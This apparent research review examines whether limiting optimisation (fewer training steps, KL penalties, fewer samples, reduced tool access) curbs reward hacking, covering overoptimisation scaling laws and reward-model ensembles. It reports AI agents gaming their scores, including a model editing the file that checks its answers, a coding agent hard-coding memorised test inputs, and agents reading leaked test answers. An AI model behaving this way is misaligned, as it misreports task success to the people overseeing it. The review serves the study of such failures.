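# Does limiting optimisation power reduce reward hacking? The empirical evidence

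## What is reward hacking, and what does it mean to limit optimisation?

Reward hacking is raising a score in ways that do not serve the score's intended purpose. It can occur wherever a computer searches for behaviour that does well on an imperfect measure. A standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

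One way to address reward hacking is to write a better score. Another is to keep the score but optimise it less, by stopping training sooner, keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, or letting it try fewer things. Whether limiting optimisation works depends a good deal on which kind of optimisation one limits and what one measures afterwards.

### Basic terms

The points in CoastRunners are a proxy reward, the score that the procedure raises. The true reward is how well the behaviour does what the designer wants, which here means racing. Designers can rarely write down the true reward, so experimenters need a stand-in for it, such as tests that the system never sees or a stronger judge. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean case, in which both rewards can be measured directly. A language model receives some numbers and a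 target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. It can also edit the file that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right, and a hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a piece of text. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more probable. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network that is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives a numerical score to any new answer. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can instead be an automatic check such as a unit test, and the method is then called reinforcement learning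 with verifiable rewards. Best-of-n does not update the policy. It draws n answers from a fixed model and shows the user only the one with the highest proxy reward.

The reference policy is the starting model, and KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far an optimised policy's probabilities have moved from it. It is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. If training shifts a model from saying yes or no with probability 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from n alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

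*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation as synonyms of reward hacking or closely related terms. This report uses specification gaming and reward hacking interchangeably. Overoptimisation is narrower, and means the part of a run in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. A system can hack its reward without overoptimisation, for instance when the exploit is present from the first step, or when it raises the score without changing the quality of the work.

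### What there is to limit

Optimisation power is, loosely, how strongly a procedure can push towards a high proxy reward. To measure it as a single number, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* to count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and express the fraction in bits. The second best of eight outcomes then scores 2 bits, because the fraction is a quarter, or 1/2². *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post, reviews this and other proposals without settling on one. Measures based on ranks don't reflect how much better one outcome is than the next. Those based on utilities change when someone rescales the utilities or adds a terrible but impossible outcome to the list. One commenter objected that an agent with two buttons would score an enormous number of bits by pressing the one that happens to bring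 about the best possible world, although neither button is harder to press.

So experimenters do not usually turn a dial marked "optimisation". They turn one of these:

| Limit | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Number of updates to the policy | How far each update moves the policy |
| Distance from the reference policy | Total shift in output probabilities, usually as KL divergence | Which outputs gain the probability |
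| Samples | Number of candidate answers compared | How misleading the top score is |
| Search depth | Number of successive moves or revisions explored | Number of branches at each level |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the rewards lie that influence a choice | Exploits that pay at once |
| Available actions | Files, tools and commands within reach | How hard the agent works the remaining ones |
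| Reasoning tokens | Length of the text a model writes before it acts | Habits that training has already formed |
| Attempts | Number of tries at one task | What a single try can do |

The right-hand column matters because a tight limit on one row can still allow a lot of optimisation on another. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a penalty, distance measured by KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Doubling the training run therefore about quadruples the distance, while doubling the samples adds about 0.7 nats at most. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods.

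Staying close to the reference policy also doesn't guarantee that a policy will exploit the proxy less. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives an example with three outputs, all worthless. The reference policy picks each with probability one third, and the proxy mistakenly gives the second a reward of 1. One permitted change moves the policy 0.28 nats, mostly towards the first output, so the average mistaken reward falls. Another moves it only 0.013 nats, but towards the second output, so the average mistaken reward rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

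The distance between two policies can be measured in several ways. KL penalties normally compare the choices the policies make in each situation, which can miss effects that build up over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward favours cheap treatment. The optimised policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at any one moment, so the measured difference is small, but over many moments the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

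The actions available to a model can determine whether it can hack its reward. In Countdown-Code, a model can cheat on its first attempt, without deep search, if it has permission to write to the file that holds the check. After imitation training on data that included a few cheating examples, followed by reinforcement learning, one seven-billion-parameter model hacked in 96 per cent of attempts, always by tampering with that file. Drawing fewer samples from the trained model would barely reduce the hacking, whereas removing its write access to the file would eliminate the exploit.

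### Three measurements, and how they disagree

Experiments on these limits measure one or more of the true reward, the proxy-true gap (the proxy reward minus the true reward, on a common scale) and the exploit rate (the share of attempts in which the model hacks). In a setting like Countdown-Code, where both rewards are 0 or 1, the average gap equals the exploit rate minus the share of attempts that solve the problem but fail the check. The gap and the exploit rate are therefore equal if all attempts that solve the problem pass the check, but they can differ in other settings.

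In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) set coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature in isolation, while hidden tests combined the same features. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. A 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table added to the gap, and that is clearly cheating. Programs whose parts each worked but failed to share state also added to it, though an honest programmer in a hurry might have written those. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking. The gap was larger for weaker models, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether they cheat more or are just worse at putting a large program together.

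A gap can even exist where nothing is wrong. If a lenient scorer adds the same bonus to every answer, the gap equals the bonus, yet the ranking of answers is perfect and no amount of optimisation will do harm. For this reason Wahi suggests subtracting the reference policy's gap, and reporting both rewards separately in any case. (Readers who go to the literature should check the sign: Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy from the true reward.)

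The exploit rate has the opposite weakness, since it depends on a rule for what counts as an exploit. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks on tables of data. Each task contained an optional shortcut that raised the public test score but did not help on hidden data. Two AI judges classed an average of 57.1 per cent of runs as hacks. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to hidden data was 0.25 in hacked runs and 0.005 in the others, but the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this is not an independent check on their verdicts. The data labels in that task were random, so there was nothing to learn. Agents often read the test answers to help them choose between candidate models, and the judges were told not to count this unless the final solution depended on the leak. Under that rule, one judge found hacking in 11.7 per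 cent of runs on the task and the other in 21.0 per cent. A rule that counted every such case would have produced a higher rate from the same transcripts.

In the same benchmark, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had by far the lowest exploit rate of the seven models, at 20.8 per cent. But it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and among the runs in which it recorded at least one, the rate was 46.8 per cent. This matters for every later result, because a limit strict enough to stop an agent from doing anything would also reduce its exploit rate to zero, so a low rate alone does not show that a limit works.

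Reductions in reward hacking therefore have to be judged alongside any loss in true performance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), closing loopholes in the environment cut the exploit rate of tool-using agents from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success stayed at about 83 per cent. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derived a rule for stopping training early that eliminated every fall in true reward in its small simulated environments, but the rule also gave up, on average, between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

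The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling exploit rates across studies, because each rate is specific to a task and a scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). It recommends that reports state, among other things, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, who decided what counted as an exploit and by what rule, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

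### What a limit can do

An experiment that tightens a limit and measures the effects properly may find that the limit prevents the exploit however long the run lasts, reduces it to a lower but stable level, only delays it, or makes reward hacking worse.

In a short experiment, delayed reward hacking looks the same as reduced reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code shows both, although it varied the share of cheating examples in the earlier imitation data, not a limit on optimisation. Cutting that share from 20 to 5 per cent would have looked like an improvement in two small models if reinforcement learning had stopped early. With further training, Llama-3.2-3B, which had started hacking later, still reached about the same rate of 80 per cent, whereas Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19 per cent instead of roughly 50.

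Limiting optimisation can worsen reward hacking if the limit obstructs the intended solution more than the shortcut. There is a hint of this in BaitBench, where agents hacked in 70.7 per cent of runs with 100 rows of data and in 47.9 per cent with 100,000 rows. Prasad and colleagues suspect that more data makes the intended signal easier to fit. The pattern did not hold on one of the three tasks, where the shortcut apparently remained the easiest way to a high score at every data size.

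### Why less optimisation might help

The usual argument starts from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam marks track knowledge fairly well until students have strong enough reasons to cheat.

Part of the law follows from statistics alone. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent random error, and we select the outputs with the highest proxy reward. Some of these outputs are good, but others score highly because of large positive errors. Gao and colleagues show that if both components follow a bell curve, an output's expected true reward is its proxy reward times Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)), with both rewards measured from their averages. With equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected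 true reward only 2 points above average, and this gap grows as selection becomes stricter.

Under this argument's assumptions, the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, only more slowly, so optimising less yields less true reward. For the true reward to start falling as the proxy rises, as it does in the overoptimisation curves of the next section, the errors must be worse. Either the scorer enormously overrates a few outputs, or the score and the goal diverge in some region of behaviour.

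Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the proxy and the true reward can diverge. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy points roughly the same way as the true reward, optimising the proxy improves both at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face to keep gaining proxy reward, which may reduce the true reward. In their experiments, which covered thousands of combinations of environment and proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases, and in the rest there was no such fall for a limit on optimisation to prevent.

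Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a broader reason for caution about unrestricted optimisation in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. Raising the proxy reward then requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for any loss from skipping the kitchen.

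Suppose the robot can now act at random. It could clean only the attic, or it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. The proxy gives 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, while the true rewards are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy that was safe before is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Once the available policies include every small adjustment of the probabilities around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are allowed. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, there is always a safe proxy that is not just a copy of the true reward, but it may not be the one the designer wrote.

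They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation. The theorem gives more support to the first remedy than the second, because a cap on distance from the reference policy still allows all the small adjustments, so in this strict sense the proxy remains hackable inside the cap. The cap can still bound the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1, an inequality in Wahi implies that a move of d nats changes the gap by at most 2√(d/2). This bound is a useful 0.14 at 0.01 nats, but it is already 0.86 at the 0.37 nats of the yes-or-no example. At the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, it exceeds any possible change.

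Laidlaw and colleagues think this condition is too strict to describe real proxies. They require instead that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy's behaviour, and they call it hacking when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. When the policy was optimised without restraint, the self-driving cars blocked the slip road so that motorway traffic could run freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. Under this definition, a policy that sometimes cheats but still earns more true reward than the reference policy is not hacking, whereas Countdown-Code would count each attempt to cheat.

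Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Hacking happens only if a damaging change of policy exists and the optimiser finds it.

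## How does true quality change as a reward model is optimised harder?

A reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, and a policy optimised against it soon produces answers unlike any in that sample. If the reward model overrates some of these answers, the policy will learn to produce more of them. Measuring the resulting loss of quality with human judges is expensive, because detecting small changes takes a great many comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human judges, and much of the later work on the question copies their design.

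### A model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 such comparisons. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores as optimisation increased. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

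One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was a sponge, which is correct. Among 100, it was a remark about tornadoes. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single prompts change erratically like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

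Two formulas describe the averages. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and both put that policy's true reward at zero:

- Best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the true reward gained per unit of distance at the start, and β is how fast that gain shrinks as the policy moves further away. They play similar roles in the reinforcement learning formula, but that formula can't be right very near the start because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to reward models scoring unfamiliar answers wrongly. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

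Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small fall in β can move it to a much larger d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

### A worked example

The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, we can rank all the answers the model could give by proxy reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1) at height u, since any of the n draws could be the best and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under this density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

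This derivation assumes that draws never tie. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence can reach at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when the better answer is always picked, but the formula keeps growing with n. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes using the probability that the reference policy gives to the chosen answer to estimate the divergence. For long answers, where exact repeats are rare, the simple formula should be accurate enough.

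This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so 16 samples achieve nine tenths of the attainable gain. True reward also falls slowly past the peak. With 10,000 samples, 68 times as many as the best setting, the policy loses about a fifth of the peak reward, and the true reward would not fall to zero until about 24 million samples.

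Limiting optimisation can at best reach the peak of the current curve, whereas a better reward model can raise that peak. In the example, cutting from 10,000 samples to 147 raises the true reward from 0.81 to its peak of 1.00. If the reward model had half the β, the same 10,000 samples would give 1.84, and the peak would rise to 2 and move out to 24 million samples. Whether anyone can halve β, and how hard that would be, is an empirical question.

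### What the coefficients depend on

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's size. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all sizes, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model was that true quality declined more slowly.

More preference data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

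Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that stronger models exploit a reward model no faster. Later results on reasoning judges, discussed below, suggest that this finding is the one most open to question.

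### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with both measured against the reference policy. A coefficient sets how closely training keeps the policy to the reference. Because DPO has no separate reward network to exploit, it was not obvious that true quality would fall.

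*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. The study used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of the constraint coefficient, with GPT-4 judging how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. With all three methods, quality again rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Under a loose constraint, the models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO.

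Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

Length seemed a likely cause of overoptimisation, because people tend to prefer longer answers and DPO exaggerates that tendency. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened. They also found that length explained more of what the policy had learned when the constraint was tight than when it was loose. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one that is tightly constrained, relies on the simplest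 features of the data. If that is right, a tight limit can reduce how much the policy changes but devote more of that change to a shortcut.

The training statistics were also little help in detecting the decline. Within each model size, the quality of a policy's summaries had no discernible relation to how accurately its implicit reward ranked the preference pairs. Someone who wants to stop at the peak therefore needs a separate measure of quality.

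*RePO* (2025), which introduces a newer preference method, also shows quality rising and then falling in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B as the threshold that filters the training pairs varies. It did not measure KL divergence, so the results are consistent with the general pattern but do not test either formula.

### When the curve does not turn down

The fall in gold score under ordinary reinforcement learning is easy to reproduce. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found it with openly available Pythia models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with the OPT family, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

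*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a recent exception. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write down which is better. A policy learned creative writing from these verdicts through online DPO, in which it keeps producing new pairs of stories for the reward model to compare. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Its verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, which turn the results of pairwise contests into a single score. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the constraint fifty-fold, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, with some small reversals but no downturn at the loosest settings.

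At its best score, the loosest run had moved only about 0.9 nats from the reference policy, by the paper's smoothed estimate. It may have stopped before its peak, so the experiment doesn't show that the constraint could be removed altogether. It does show that a limit can be too tight, because the policy at the tightest setting reached only about a third of the rating it could have had.

Other runs in the same study did peak and then decline. Policies trained on judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained on judges that answered directly. One policy peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one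 at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Stronger policies seem to have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, contrary to Gao's result. But the larger policies may also have moved further from their starting point with each step, and Gao measured peaks in KL divergence rather than steps.

A theoretical result helps explain why some curves flatten without falling. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove part of their case with an idealised proxy that scores each answer at its expected true reward given the preference data. Answers that the data don't cover are scored at the average. The expected proxy reward and the expected true reward are then always equal, so harder optimisation can stop helping but can't do harm on average. A real reward model has no such guarantee because it extrapolates,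 and true quality starts to fall when optimisation favours answers that the model wrongly scores highly.

Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that allows for other patterns in true quality, including a decline from the start and a decline followed by a recovery. If quality declines from the start, it is best not to optimise at all, but if it later recovers, stopping as soon as it drops would be a mistake.

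### How much better scoring can buy

Aouad and colleagues also repeated Gao's best-of-n experiment with newer models to measure the value of preference data. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The number of preference comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried up to 8,192 samples per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score.

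This best score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Because ln M explained 99.0 per cent, the square root is hard to establish from that proxy alone, but it fit significantly better for the two larger ones. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

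Their theory connects the data to the limit on optimisation. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. With little data, a generous KL budget is wasted or worse, and with a tight budget the extra data goes unused. The two should therefore grow together, but slowly, as ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 extra nats. The experiments tested how the peak depends on M; they did not test this rule for setting the budget in an actual training run.

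Preference data can also be more useful if it is collected on the current policy's answers. Developers often do this, then retrain the reward model and optimise again. From their reinforcement learning formula, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a run into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the final true reward, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round. A second round would then add 0.69βd, and a fourth only another 0.29βd.

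Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four rounds of RLHF with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third and none eliminated it. Training on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than training on only the latest batch. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer, because policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation.

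Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update part of it at every training step. They report win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher on a standard chat benchmark. The method needs no new human labels because it treats the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones. If the reward model ranks those answers in the wrong order, the update will reinforce the error.

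A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably predict how well it will hold up under optimisation. Gao found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust. In Raychev and colleagues' study, however, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than direct judges at every size, yet the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference. Even among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already bigger than the policy.

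### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

Suppose four of the five give an answer 1 point and the fifth wrongly gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. A competing answer that gets 1.5 from all five would lose under the mean but win under the other two rules.

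The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Under best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, groups of reward models beat the average single model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Because these comparisons come from the end of the run, some of the gap would have closed if optimisation against a single model that had passed its peak had been stopped earlier.

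In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. The size of the penalty needed gives the most direct comparison between limiting optimisation and improving the scoring. A single reward model needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which reduced performance considerably. The groups of five needed only 0.01 and lost almost no performance. Five reward models take more computing resources to train and run than one, though *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* got much of the benefit from a single network with three scoring heads.

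Reward models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, which weakens all these schemes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) quantifies this effect. If J judges each have errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the error of their mean has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), the same as for J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Across several model families, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

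They also prove that the highest-scoring of K candidates has a score that exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, leaving aside any bonus common to all candidates. Here v measures the spread of the judges' average error. If the errors follow a bell curve, replacing one judge with four such judges lowers this bound as much as cutting the number of candidates from 32 to 10, while still considering all 32.

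In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem, moving from one judge to five clearly reduced the inflation but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.8 percentage points. No other rule for combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean at selecting correct answers. Differences in setup may explain the apparent conflict with Coste's results. The rules performed differently there over a search of up to 12,500 samples, while Afrin and Shihab's small model solved only 3 per cent of problems per attempt, which left few correct answers to choose from.

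Disagreement among the judges is also an unreliable warning sign. When they all overrate the same kind of answer, their scores agree, so the variance penalty is small where it should be large. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish a shared error from real quality. Telling them apart requires an outside measurement, such as a known correct answer.

### The gold model is itself a model

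The same difficulty affects the experiments that established the curve. In Gao and colleagues' riddle example, the winner among 30,000 samples was a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the sponge answer, so anyone reading only the scores would conclude that quality had recovered. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, and that similarities between reward models might make the results unrepresentative.

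If the gold and proxy models share a bias, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve on both. The measured peak would then come too late, and a limit based on it would be too loose. Raychev and colleagues' stories give reason to worry about this. In one of the settings where direct judges came out ahead, 94 per cent of the policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. A different and much larger judge, comparing the two kinds of policy, preferred the stories from direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance.

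The choice of stand-in matters most where there is no right answer to check. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate gold judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an answer that one judge rated highly tended to get a low rating from the other. On such prompts, the peak an experimenter finds could depend on which judge they chose as gold.

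The models in Gao's experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for systems that can, and advise against relying on them for such systems.

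## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually includes a charge for moving away from the reference policy, to keep the policy among answers that the reward model can score reliably. Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where the coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of moving one nat. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and β = 0 removes the limit.

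### The exact solution

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. For a given prompt, it gives each output y the probability

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability, r(y) is the proxy reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

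Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. A mediocre one has probability 0.9, a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0. A good one has probability 0.0999, and both its rewards are 1. An exploit has probability 0.0001, a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The average true reward therefore equals the probability of the good answer.

| β | Mediocre | Good | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
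|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 82% | 4.5% | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 4% | 96% | 8.73 |

Even the strictest setting in the table makes the exploit six times as common as it was before training. Lowering β helps at first because the good answer starts out a thousand times as common as the exploit. But the ratio of exploits to good answers is about 0.001 × exp(1/β), so exploits outnumber good answers once β falls below about 0.145. True reward peaks at 84 per cent near β = 0.22, but a designer who doesn't know about the exploit can't calculate that β.

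There may also be no useful value of β. Wahi applies the same formula to five outputs and two faulty scorers. With a scorer that overrates rare answers, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The other scorer gives 0.9 to a worthless answer that the reference policy already produces half the time. With that scorer, true reward falls as soon as the penalty is weak enough for the policy to move away from the reference.

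### Rewards that only pass or fail

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct program and a program that hacks the tests usually get the same score. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for both, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as a baseline. At the exact optimum, the penalty affects how often the model passes the check, but the share of hacks among the accepted answers to a prompt is the same for every β.

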